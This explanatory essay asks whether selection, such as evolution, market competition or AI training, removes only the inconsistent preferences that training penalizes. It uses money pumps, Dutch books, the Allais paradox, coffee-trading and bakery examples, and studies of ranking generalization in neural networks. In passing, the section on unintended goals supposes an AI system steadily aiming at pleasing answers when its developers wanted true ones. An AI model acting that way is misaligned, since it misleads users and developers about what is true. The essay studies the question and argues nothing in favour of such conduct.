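# Whether selection removes only the incoherences that are penalized in training

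## What is incoherence, and when does it cost an agent anything?

An agent is anything that makes choices with some regularity, such as a person, a honeybee, a firm or an AI system. It is incoherent when its choices or beliefs conflict with each other, so that it does worse by its own standards than it could have. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied such conflicts for most of a century. More recently, AI safety researchers have studied them too, because they often assume in their predictions that very capable machines will pursue goals consistently.

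Most agents are products of selection, meaning any process that makes behaviour more common when it scores better. Examples include natural selection, competition between firms, and AI training, in which a program scores a system's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the system toward whatever scored well. People disagree about what selection does to incoherence. On one view, it removes an incoherence only where that incoherence lowers the score, and the rest survive until a new situation exposes them. On the opposing view, the easiest way to succeed at many varied tasks is to be consistent in general, so selection also removes incoherences that were never tested. Judging between these views requires a definition of incoherence that excludes ordinary mistakes, and an account of when incoherence makes an agent do worse.

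### Preferences that run in a circle

The simplest rule for preferences is transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a traveller who breaks this rule, an example that goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a city it prefers. Starting in Berkeley, it rides to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley. It has spent $150 to end up where it began, and it may repeat the trip.

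A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. The criticism of the traveller doesn't depend on anyone else's view of which city is best. It assumes only that the traveller would rather have $150 than not, since staying at home would have given it the same city and more money. Coherence is therefore consistency among an agent's own choices and beliefs, such that no available alternative is better by its own standards in every case. Some philosophers require more than consistency. Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence*, hold that coherent attitudes must support one another, whereas a preference for strawberries over apples and one for *Star Wars* over *Star Trek* merely don't conflict. For the question of losses, only conflict between attitudes matters.

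A traveller who looks ahead can escape this particular loop. It knows that once in San Jose it would pay to return to Berkeley, so the second taxi really leads to Berkeley with less money, and it likes San Francisco better than that. It takes the first taxi and refuses the second. But Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a pump that foresight does not block, because the payment comes first. In taxi terms, a driver in Berkeley offers to go away for $50. If the traveller declines, he will offer a free ride to San Jose, and if it declines that, a free ride to San Francisco. The traveller reasons backwards:

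- It would accept the ride to San Francisco, which it prefers to Berkeley.
- Declining San Jose therefore means ending up in San Francisco, and it prefers San Jose, so it would accept that ride.
- Declining to pay therefore means ending up in San Jose, and being in Berkeley instead is worth $50 to it.

So it pays $50 to stay in a city where it could have stayed for nothing by saying no three times.

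An agent can also lose without anyone exploiting it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives he saves. For $1,000,000 he can buy a liver transplant that saves one child, and for $10,000 he can train nurses in hygiene and save an expected 100 patients. If he buys the transplant and turns down the training, he saves an expected 99 fewer people and spends $990,000 more than if he had done the reverse. His two decisions put incompatible prices on a life, so he saves fewer people than the same budget allows.

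### Gambles and the two-cent switch

Choices under uncertainty bring in a second rule, independence. If an agent prefers X to Y, it should also prefer a lottery between X and some third thing Z to a lottery between Y and Z, provided Z is equally likely in both. The possibility of getting Z instead should make no difference to how X and Y compare. The best-known violation carries the name of the economist Maurice Allais. In Yudkowsky's version people face one of two choices:

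| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take A in the first choice, and most people in a separate group take B in the second. But the second choice is just the first preceded by a coin toss, where one side of the coin means getting nothing.

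No way of valuing money fits both answers. Let u stand for how much an amount is worth to the person, with u($0) = 0. Taking A in choice 1 means u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). Taking B in choice 2 means 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), the opposite. The contradiction remains even if the fifth million matters less than the first, because u can already reflect that.

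The conflict becomes a loss if the person can pay to move a switch between A and B. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss will decide whether they get nothing or go on to choice 1 with the switch as it stands. Before the toss they are in effect facing choice 2, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If they win the toss, they are facing choice 1, and they pay another penny to move it back to A. Leaving the switch alone would have been better whichever way the coin landed. They would have had the same million and two more cents if they won the toss, and the same nothing and one more cent if they lost.

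This second example is more contestable than the taxis. Transitivity and independence, together with two more technical conditions, imply that an agent chooses as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average. But that result only concerns how preferences can be described. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that it contains nothing about losses, so it takes a separate argument to get from a broken rule to a loss. The main objection to independence is that the Allais choices look perfectly rational to many people, and Gustafsson tries to answer it in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) goes further than the objection and argues that an agent can drop the rule without becoming exploitable, for example by settling on a plan before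 the toss and keeping to it. A person who moves the switch to B and then leaves it there has paid one penny for the gamble they wanted. The two-cent loss therefore comes from the Allais preferences combined with a habit of choosing afresh at each step. Gustafsson thinks this defense fails once the plan-keeping is spelled out, and the dispute is unresolved.

### Beliefs that do not add up

Coherent beliefs follow the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Yudkowsky asks them for one apple and promises 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. By their own numbers the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and they lose a fifth of an apple however the coin falls. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated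 probabilities is safe from every Dutch book if and only if some single consistent assignment of probabilities contains them all. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) bases a test for AI systems on this result, and the test can be run without waiting to see how events turn out.

The conflict is often harder to see than with the coin. Take a bookmaker who sells and buys three kinds of ticket, each paying $1:

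- At 60 cents, a ticket that pays if it rains.
- At 70 cents, a ticket that pays if the train is late, with a refund if the day stays dry.
- At 20 cents, a ticket that pays if it rains and the train is late.

The price of the last ticket should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. A customer who buys ten of these underpriced tickets and sells the bookmaker ten of each of the other two makes $4 if the day is dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the train is late. Someone could arrive at each price in a separate, sensible conversation about weather or trains, and only a person who compared all three would notice the inconsistency.

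### Mistakes, other people's goals, and noise

A belief can be false without being incoherent. Someone who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails is wrong about the coin and will lose money on average if they bet at those odds, but no set of bets makes them lose for certain, because their probabilities add up to 100%. Fogal and Risberg draw the same distinction between structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit each other, and substantive rationality, which is roughly whether the person has good reasons for them. Andrews notes that a model's probabilities can match the observed frequencies on many events and still be incoherent, or be coherent and match the frequencies badly.

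An unintended goal is also not an incoherence. An AI system that steadily aims at pleasing answers when its developers wanted true ones may still be consistent with itself. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) has an example where the two are easy to confuse. An agent values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. This isn't incoherent if Tuesday balls are a different good to the agent. But if the agent shops for an owner who doesn't care what day it is, the owner might refuse a red ball at $13 and the agent might then buy one for $15 on Tuesday. Together they have wasted $2, although each is consistent alone.

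The human taste for sugar presumably helped people survive when sweet food was scarce, and it harms their health where sweets are cheap. This is an evolutionary mismatch, in which an evolved trait does badly because the environment has changed. The taste may now also reduce reproductive success, which natural selection favors. But a person who knows the risks and prefers cake to extra months of life has made no mistake by their own standards. They would be incoherent if, for instance, they paid for the cake, then paid to have it taken out of the house, and then paid for it again.

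Noise can also be confused with incoherence, partly because of vocabulary. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of AI models into bias, which recurs on every attempt at a task, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. It calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This quantity is useful, but it differs from the incoherence discussed here. The traveller who makes the $150 taxi loop every day is incoherent but shows no variance. An agent whose price for a red ball varies between $11 and $13 may well lose money by buying on a high guess and selling on a low one, yet its average price of $12 doesn't conflict with anything. Repeating the same question distinguishes the two cases, because noise averages out while a circular preference remains.

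### Which outcomes count as the same?

All of this assumes that one can tell when two outcomes are the same, and there is an awkward result about what happens without that assumption. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, observes that any behaviour whatever maximizes some utility function. Take the complete history h of the world up to the moment of choice, and define

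U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

By this measure the agent gets the highest possible score at every step, and any other course of action scores lower. The taxi traveller counts as a perfect maximizer who wanted exactly that sequence of rides. A robot that twitches at random also counts as a perfect maximizer. Grace gives the everyday example of a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The airline has not money-pumped the tourist, because the tourist wanted to have been in Paris.

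Shah's point is correct, so calling an agent incoherent is meaningful only if we specify something beyond its behaviour. One option is to specify which outcomes count as the same. The traveller's loop is a loss if "in Berkeley after three pointless rides" and "in Berkeley" are the same outcome apart from the money. Gustafsson proposes to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This prevents the traveller from excusing the loop by claiming that the outcomes differ, but it relies on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about. Testing a language model raises a practical form of the problem. A model can play a weather forecaster in one conversation and a novelist in another, and it isn't clear that the two should agree about the chance of rain. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for a whole batch of questions and looking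 for conflicts only within that batch.

The other option is to define an agent's preferences by its internal workings. Grace describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for evenings alone, when the ordinary membership cost $5. Judging only by its behaviour, the program might just enjoy agreeing with salespeople. But if it wants its user to have gym access and money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then it is incoherent and has a reason to change that it would lack if it simply enjoyed agreeing. The weakness of this approach is that there is no settled account of what counts as a preference inside an animal or a neural network. Grace suggests something that tends to favour certain outcomes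 across a range of circumstances.

### When a conflict costs something

The chance of ever meeting a money pump doesn't matter to the philosophical question of what rationality requires. Gustafsson says that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on the situations it happens to find itself in. For selection, however, that chance is nearly all that matters. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes a related point about agents that might reform themselves, which will do so only if, among other things, they can detect the conflict and the realistic chance of loss is large enough to bother with. Selection can work without the agent detecting the conflict, but only if the loss affects the agent's score.

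The training distribution is the set of situations in which selection scores behaviour, along with how often each occurs. For a species, it is the ancestral environment. Situations that were absent or very rare during selection are off-distribution. An incoherence is penalized if it lowers the score, compared with an available alternative, in situations on the training distribution. It is untested if its conflicting parts never come up together in a scored situation, so it does not lower the score during selection.

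Consider a trading program that deals in tins of coffee at a harbour market and a town market. It wants money and coffee, and a tin is a tin to it wherever it stands. Even so, it acts as if a tin were worth $15 at the harbour and $10 in town. Its developers score it by the cash it ends the day with, plus $12 for each tin. During training it visits only one market a day, and every price it meets there is either below $9 or above $16. At the low prices it buys, at the high ones it sells, and it does this in both markets. A program that valued a tin at $12 everywhere would make exactly the same trades and get exactly the same score. (Yudkowsky's hospital administrator can be equally hard to read: if he accepts everything below $500,000 a life, refuses everything above $600,000 and sees no offers in between, any price in the gap fits him.)

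Suppose the program can now visit both markets in one day, when tins sell for $14 at the harbour and a buyer in town pays $11. It buys a tin at the harbour, a gain of $1 by its harbour price, and sells one in town, a gain of $1 by its town price. It then has as many tins as before and $3 less. Twenty rounds cost it $60. Its two prices are the same as in training, but it can now buy in one market and sell in the other.

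If such days had made up a fraction f of training, the conflict would have cost an average of 3f dollars a day, assuming one round on each such day. At one day in ten, that is 30 cents, which could plausibly be enough to affect selection. At one day in a million, it is three ten-thousandths of a cent, which would be lost in the normal variation in coffee profits. Training could also have corrected the prices without ever joining the markets. If the program had used a harbour price of $14 on an ordinary day, it would have overpaid by $2 as measured by the score. Selection would then have pushed its harbour valuation down, removing part of the conflict as a side effect. So an incoherence goes unpenalized only while each of its parts is harmless where selection scores it and training never brings the parts together. When both conditions hold, the two-price and one-price programs get the same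 score, so the score alone does not determine which of them training will produce.

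## What does each side of the argument claim?

The coffee-trading program with two prices for a tin does exactly as well in training as the one with a single price. People who expect incoherence to survive selection think such ties are common and that nothing else reliably favours the consistent program. Their opponents think that ties become rare as agents become more capable, or that something else usually favours the consistent program when ties occur.

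### The argument for persistence

The argument that incoherence persists has four premises:

1. Selection acts only through scored behaviour.
2. If each part of an incoherence is harmless alone, the incoherence lowers the score only where its parts meet.
3. For many incoherences, training contains few such meetings or none.
4. Nothing else repairs the incoherences that remain.

If all four are true, many incoherences survive training and start costing the agent something when a new situation brings their parts together.

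Selection acts through scored behaviour almost by definition. But a change that raises the score in one situation may also alter what the agent does in others, which is called correlated change. So selection can change behaviour that it never scores, but it can't target that behaviour. *The Things We Do* argues that natural selection therefore can't prepare a species for a future climate, food supply or predator, and that the normal fate of a species is extinction.

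The premise about meetings is also nearly definitional, since it follows from what "penalized" means once we assume that each part is harmless alone. How often the parts meet is an empirical matter, and simple counting gives some reason to think that many pairs never do. Suppose the coffee program learns a separate price in each of 1,000 markets. There are 499,500 pairs of markets whose prices could conflict. If it visits two markets a day for 10,000 days, at least 98% of the pairs never come up together. (This turns out to be less damaging than it looks, because prices can constrain one another indirectly.)

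The premise most open to challenge is that nothing else repairs the incoherences that training does not penalize, because defending it means ruling out many other sources of repair. Correlated change might repair them, as might the learner's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training equally well. The agent or its makers might also notice a conflict and correct it. *The Things We Do* gives another reason for caution. Most organisms can adjust their behaviour within their own lifetimes, so natural selection is not the only thing that shapes it.

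*Contra "Strong Coherence"* (DragonGod, 2023) gives a reason to believe the premise anyway. It argues that selection builds habits of thought that went along with high scores in the past, each tied to the contexts in which it was rewarded. Fear, play and friendship presumably helped mammals survive and reproduce, yet mammals value them for their own sake, without calculating their effect on reproduction. An agent shaped this way has no master goal it could use to correct its separate habits.

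However, DragonGod's argument targets agents with one fixed utility function for everything, and coherence in the sense used here requires much less. Someone can care about friends, music and money, in ways that shift with the context, without ever giving something up only to end up back where they started. A commenter on the essay suggests a middle position in which an agent's motives gradually stop interfering with each other, at least over things it cares about a lot, without merging into a single goal. So evidence that animals have many motives doesn't by itself show that they are incoherent.

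### The argument that optimization removes incoherence

Yudkowsky makes the opposing case in the Arbital entry that contains the taxi example. It can also be put as four premises:

1. An incoherent agent sometimes does things that an available alternative beats in every case, by the agent's own standards.
2. Sufficiently strong and general optimization removes behaviour that a cheap alternative beats.
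3. Highly capable agents come from optimization of that kind.
4. If people can predict an incoherence in advance, a cheap calculation can find it, and if it is large enough for people to care about, it costs the agent enough to be worth removing.

The conclusion is that people should not be able to name in advance a large incoherence that a highly capable agent will show.

The first premise only restates the definition of incoherence. For the second, a particular loss is enough to start the correction, even if nobody recognizes the behaviour as irrational or knows any decision theory. A traveller may notice that they have spent $150 on taxis and decide to stay home. Reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more or less likely according to a reward, may favour staying home because it leaves more money. Natural selection may do the same through fitness.

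In his summary, Yudkowsky describes "sufficiently" strong and general optimization as enough "to reliably eliminate" dominated behaviour. Read literally, that makes the premise true by definition, so the empirical question is whether the processes that actually produce capable agents are that strong and general. In a companion entry, Yudkowsky put the probability of this at 75% for agents powerful enough to affect humanity's survival. The exception he has in mind is a system that gets its power from running a fixed set of algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power, and that its makers somehow prevent from improving itself or building other agents. It isn't obvious whether a neural network fits this exception, because a known algorithm trains it using a great deal of computing power, but the trained network is itself heavily optimized.

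Yudkowsky also accepts that no agent with finite computing power can be perfectly coherent. For example, an agent might give a low probability that a theorem is true, then a higher probability that both the theorem and a certain lemma are true, because the lemma suggests a way to prove the theorem that the agent hadn't thought of before. These answers conflict, since two statements can't be more likely to hold together than one of them alone. He claims that conflicts will disappear if they are easy to find and harmful to keep, but that conflicts like this one may remain.

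He concedes two exceptions. One covers incoherences that do no damage at all, so removing them isn't worth even a little computation. It doesn't cover untested incoherences like the coffee program's, because they are harmless only during selection.

The other loophole, which fits them well, is that a process could be sufficient to produce a highly advanced agent and still be certain to overlook a particular form of incoherence. Yudkowsky adds that the agent itself would also have to tolerate the incoherence, or it would modify itself to remove it. Those who argue that incoherences persist are in effect claiming that this loophole is the normal case. The two sides therefore disagree less about logic than about how much incoherence selection overlooks and what a capable agent does about whatever incoherence remains. Yudkowsky himself advises against making safety depend on advanced agents being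 coherent, unless there is a fallback.

### How small corrections might add up

Selection never compares all of an agent's choices at once, so those who argue that it removes incoherence in general must explain how limited corrections could produce general consistency. Yudkowsky has suggested how this could happen. Suppose an agent trades five apples on Monday for something that it trades for two oranges on Tuesday, then trades the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. In his account, training that removes many small losses like this one makes each trade fit the neighbouring trades, so that together they approximate a single consistent set of values. He compares this to the light in a laser, which all lines up although nothing inside the laser enforces the alignment at every point.

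In the example of the 1,000 coffee markets, 999 comparisons are enough to link all 499,500 pairs of prices if training ties the first market's price to the second's, the second's to the third's, and so on. Two markets that never appear on the same day can still end up with the same price because of the markets between them. The fact that most pairs never meet is therefore much weaker evidence that most pairs can conflict.

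Selection can correct prices between neighbouring markets and still leave a large incoherence between distant ones, because it doesn't remove gaps too small to cause a bad trade. Suppose a gap of 50 cents is that small. A chain of eleven markets has ten such gaps, so the first and last prices can differ by $5 without any neighbouring pair losing money. A direct trade between the first and last markets would then be costly. If training contains two groups of markets with no link between them, correcting prices within each group need not make them consistent between the groups.

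Others who share Yudkowsky's view make a bolder claim, that consistency is a skill. They argue that plans whose steps work together have a lot in common, whatever the plans are for, so an agent can get better at making them in general. Such plans also help with nearly every task. On this view, when AI developers look for programs that can do many different things, their search strongly favours programs that tend towards consistency everywhere.

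The claim requires training to give credit to whatever part of the agent caused the success. A program that uses one procedure to value tins in every market has a general solution, so an improvement made at the harbour carries over to the town. A program with a separate procedure for each market has a conditional policy, and training can improve each procedure without making them agree. So the skill argument works if capable agents mostly have general solutions, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

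### Other sources of pressure

Selection is only one of the things that could push an agent toward coherence. Grace lists three routes: the agent may have reasons to reform its own preferences, the process that creates it (whether deliberate design or selection for success) may favour coherence, and coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

These routes operate at different times, so the later ones may repair what training misses. Training can penalize only the conflicts that come up during it. Competition continues afterwards, so a rival or a customer may exploit the coffee program's two prices on the first day the program visits both markets. An agent that reforms itself might fix the conflict before losing any money, if it can imagine that situation in advance.

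Grace also expects reform to make small changes. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on about twelve than acquire a strange new desire that makes its old choices consistent. The reformed agent wastes less and pursues mostly the same things more forcefully. She compares an unreformed agent to a company that rotates through three chief executives, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside the core business the next.

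She says that nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Hundreds of thousands of years were evidently not enough to make human beings coherent, and people still insist on their answers to the Allais gambles. But she acknowledges that this evidence is hard to apply to machines, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution a very long time. Selection may even have favored apparent incoherence in people, since hypocrisy can be an advantage in a social species.

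### Is there anything to make coherent?

In the comments on Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection. He wants to know what it would mean for any real agent to maximize expected utility before asking how likely an advanced AI is to do so. Grace looks for an agent's preferences inside it, but he thinks her tentative definition of a preference ends up relying on behaviour.

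Ngo compared utility to a computer game character's health points. The character dies when the points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, for instance that more is always better. Real people also die when they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would still be a great achievement if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed about that use but thought the same theory would mislead anyone trying to build an artificial liver, because it contains nothing about cells or metabolism.

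This is a serious problem for predictions that selection will give an agent a single utility function, but less serious for the narrower question of whether selection removes particular conflicts. We can say that the coffee program wastes $3 a round knowing only that it treats tins as interchangeable and ranks more money above less. Kokotajlo's point applies here, since the concept can be good enough to detect a loss without being a theory of the mind. But Ngo's objection does limit how far one can generalize, because without an account of what an agent's preferences are, nobody can count its incoherences and say what fraction selection has removed.

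In the same discussion, Shah narrowed his disagreement with Grace. He clarified that he accepted that an agent which already cares about things has reason to pursue them consistently, but he doubted that a system must care about something because it is very intelligent. Grace proposed distinguishing between weakly having goals, as when outcomes sometimes affect a system's decisions, and strongly having them, which means pursuing them consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence arguments describe some pressure from the weak condition toward the strong one, and that the size of this pressure is unclear. Shah's original doubt still applies to systems that don't even weakly have goals, and the argument that selection removes incoherences may not apply to those systems at all.

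### Capable minds and long tasks

Another doubt comes from observing people. Those who want more power to act in the world earn money, make influential friends and take courses. This leaves them less time for the long walks, reflection and trials of very different ways of living that people use to understand and reconcile their own desires. Any finite mind has to divide its effort between knowledge of itself, which coherence requires, and knowledge of the world, which makes up most of capability. People and language models also learn many tangled habits from others before they can reflect on them, and they may never finish untangling them.

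One answer is that this confuses coherence with self-discovery. An agent can have complicated, fuzzy and changing desires and still avoid actions that get it less of everything it wants. By that standard, most effective people are fairly coherent most of the time, especially when they pursue something definite such as money.

Another view is that coherence is a requirement of tasks rather than of minds. Completing a complicated project takes thousands of actions in different areas that all serve the same end, so anything that completes it has to behave like an agent with that end, even if it is a team or a program running for a week. A person who spends twenty minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers is extremely consistent while doing so, regardless of how consistent they are in the rest of their life.

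The sceptics can accept most of this, because a program can be consistent within each task and still be inconsistent between tasks. The coffee program, for example, is consistent on each of its training days. But the answer does establish that the length and breadth of tasks matter. If a single task takes the program through every market for a year, it uses both of its prices within that task, and training penalizes an incoherence that previously went untested. So as developers train AI systems on longer projects, the premise that training rarely exposes such conflicts should become less true, at least for conflicts that arise within a single project.

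### The same dispute about firms

Economists argued over a very similar question in the middle of the twentieth century. They assumed in their theories that firms maximize profit, although managers plainly used habits and rules of thumb. The dispute was over whether competition could make the assumption hold anyway.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gives a cautious yes. It imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road, and an economist who knows where the petrol is can predict this without assuming that any driver planned it. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves there too, even though no driver has changed course.

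Alchian's claim is limited in two ways. A firm survives if it makes some profit, even if it could have made more, just as the fastest runner wins a race in which everyone loafs. And competition can select only among actions that firms try. He thought economists might be "pushing [their] luck" in expecting responses to a changed environment to converge on the best one. He was also wary of treating survival as evidence of skill. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when the players drew level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

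Milton Friedman went further in 1953, in a passage that *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* quotes. He argued that the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour could be habit, chance or anything else. If the firm happens to act as an informed maximizer would, it prospers and grows, and if not, it loses resources. He concluded that economists may treat the surviving firms as if they maximized.

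Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked under what conditions competition would select firms that maximize profit. Alchian's point was that competition can choose only among actions that firms actually try. This suggests one limit, that competition can't test a firm's responses to conditions the firm has never met. Suppose two bakeries in separate towns sell the same cake. Each would have 100 customers a day if the cake were free, and loses ten for every dollar on the price. A cake costs $2 to make. One baker calculates that the best price is $6, which brings in 40 customers and a profit of $160. The other charges three times the cost, which is also $6. As long as the cost stays at $2, their profits are identical and competition can't favour either. Then the cost rises to $4. The first baker recalculates and charges $7, for a profit of $90. The second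 charges $12 and sells nothing.

The second baker's price is a bad response to a new situation and need not involve two conflicting choices, so Friedman's question is not exactly the question about coherence. But as with the coffee programs, the two rules agree in every situation where selection has operated, so selection can't favor one over the other.

In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971), Winter proved that competition can lead an industry to the outcome that standard theory predicts for maximizers, even if its firms keep any satisfactory routine and search for a better one only when profits disappoint. But selection may work badly even under conditions that firms have already met. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on skill and luck. If luck tends to last and is occasionally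 extreme, the best results come increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. An incoherence can therefore survive even though it is penalized, when the penalty is small compared with everything else that affects the score.

### A strong and a weak reading

The claim that selection removes only penalized incoherences has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, selection removes an incoherence only if training penalizes it, and untested ones remain until a new situation exposes them. On the weak reading, selection removes penalized incoherences first and most reliably, and removes untested ones later, less often, or only under certain kinds of training.

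A hypothetical agent begins training with 100 penalized incoherences and 100 untested ones. Random changes alone would remove five of each, and training removes 90 of the penalized ones. On the strong reading, about five of the untested ones should disappear too. If 40 disappear, the strong reading is false, but the weak one could still be true. If 90 disappear just as quickly as the penalized ones, both readings are false, and consistency has spread to untested cases about as well as its defenders could hope.

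Evidence against the strong reading has to show that selection makes untested incoherences disappear more often than chance would explain. An agent's consistent behavior in a new situation isn't enough, since the agent may never have had the conflict, or its training may have brought the conflicting parts together in a way nobody noticed. Researchers need to know what the agent did before selection and what selection scored. Repairs from other sources, such as an engineer rewriting the coffee program's prices, don't affect the strong reading, but they refute the further premise that nothing else repairs the rest.

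The weak reading is harder to refute, and someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument could also accept it as a description of the order in which incoherences disappear. It would be hard to defend if untested incoherences regularly disappeared as fast and as completely as penalized ones of similar size, or if penalized incoherences often outlasted untested ones under strong selection.

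## Can selection change choices it never tests?

On the strong reading, an untested incoherence disappears only by chance. That reading is wrong if training on some choices regularly makes unscored choices more consistent. This can happen when an agent uses the same stored information for both kinds of choice, so the answer depends a good deal on how the agent stores its preferences.

### Ten goods and nine tests

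Suppose an agent trades ten goods, A to J, and its developers want it to prefer A to B, B to C, and so on down to J. In training, they offer it only the nine pairs of neighbouring goods and reward it for taking the better good each time. The other 36 possible pairs, such as A and C, never come up.

Suppose the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for each pair. Training corrects nine entries and leaves the other 36 unchanged. There are 2^36 ways to fill in those 36 entries, about 69 billion, and only the one that always puts the earlier letter first is transitive. If coin tosses had filled them in, the agent would on average have circular preferences over 32 of the 120 possible sets of three goods. Someone could build a money pump from any of these circles, but training penalizes none of them.

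Now suppose the agent gives each good a single score and always takes the higher-scoring one. It gets the nine neighbouring pairs right only if the ten scores descend from A to J. A then scores higher than J, although the agent has never chosen between them. All 45 choices are consistent, although the other 36 were never penalized.

This second agent isn't a counterexample to the strong reading, though, because it could never have had a circular preference. Any ten different scores give a consistent ranking, even before training. Testing the strong reading requires an agent that can be incoherent but whose choices still depend on something in common.

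Cheng and Lippl (2026) analyse networks of this mixed kind in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*. The network's preference between two items is the difference between their scores plus a separate adjustment for that pair. The mix ranges from 0 (scores alone) to 1 (pair adjustments alone), and simple networks typically fall between 0 and 0.3. If such a network starts with no preferences and learns only the neighbouring pairs of one ranking, it gets every distant pair right as long as the mix is below 1.

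An agent that already has preferences is a harder case. Suppose its scores for four goods fall by 0.1 at each step from A to D, but it adds 2 in favour of D when comparing D with A, and 2.5 in favour of C when comparing C with A. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, but also D to A. Its choices are a little noisy, so training makes it more reliable by widening the gap between neighbours to 1. A's score is now 3 above D's, which outweighs the adjustment of 2, so the agent prefers A to D. Training has removed an incoherence that it never tested. But A's score is only 2 above C's, so the agent still prefers C to A, and a smaller cycle through A, B and C remains. Because score gaps add up along the ranking, widening them repairs distant pairs more easily than close ones.

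Shared scores can also spread an inconsistency. Cheng and Lippl trained their model on nine items in order, plus one exception in which the sixth item beats the fourth. If the items are labeled A to I, D beats E, E beats F, and F beats D. Such a loop can be correct, as with the odds between some Texas Hold'em hands. A good learner would memorize the loop and still put C above G, since C ranks above everything in the loop and G ranks below it. Some versions of the model do this. In others, the exception lowers the scores of the items before the loop and raises those after it, until the model puts G above C, a pair that training never included.

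Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four small language models on similar rankings, such as rankings of made-up sports teams. The models mostly ranked untrained pairs correctly when both items were on the same side of the loop. When the items were on opposite sides, some models did well and others were wrong more than half the time. Training the models on one inconsistency had produced other inconsistencies in pairs they weren't trained on.

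### The same question between contexts

A single score for each good determines the untested choices only if the agent uses that score everywhere. Suppose that, like the coffee program, the agent trades at a harbour and in a town. Training tests the four neighbouring pairs from A to E at the harbour and the five from E to J in town. An agent with one set of scores ends up with the same ranking in both places. An agent with a separate set for each market does just as well in training and is transitive within each market.

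However, its harbour training doesn't constrain where it ranks F to J. It may prefer G to F at the harbour and F to G in town. A trader could then money-pump it by swapping its G for F in town and its F for G at the harbour, charging a small fee each time. The training is consistent with 30,240 harbour rankings and 5,040 town rankings, which make about 152 million combinations. The two rankings agree on every pair in only one of these combinations.

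The separate scores for each market raise the same problem as the separate table entries for each pair. An agent could instead use shared scores with an adjustment for each market, so that training in one market would partly correct its choices in the other.

Language models can have two rankings of the same items, one learned in training and one stated in a prompt. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, created this situation in small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They made one ranking far more common than any other in training, then gave the network a context that reversed it. When the network answered immediately, it tended to follow the familiar ranking, and on all but the neighbouring pairs it agreed with the context less often than chance. When it could first work through the stated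 relations step by step, it shifted towards the ranking in the context, and more distant pairs took more steps. So the same network could give opposite answers to the same question, depending on how long it reasoned.

### Coherence as a set of local constraints

An agent that plans ahead stores values for situations as well as for goods. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth explains coherence as a relation between these stored values and illustrates it with a game. The player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns. On each turn, the player applies one of four operations to it, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. Only the final number earns points.

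An efficient player stores a value for every number at every turn, which is the best final score they can reach from there. From 23 on turn 5, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the stored value of 23 on turn 5 should equal the highest stored value among those four numbers on turn 6. If every value satisfies its own constraint of this kind and the final values are right, the player gets the best possible score just by moving each turn to the number with the highest stored value, without anyone having to check all the values at once.

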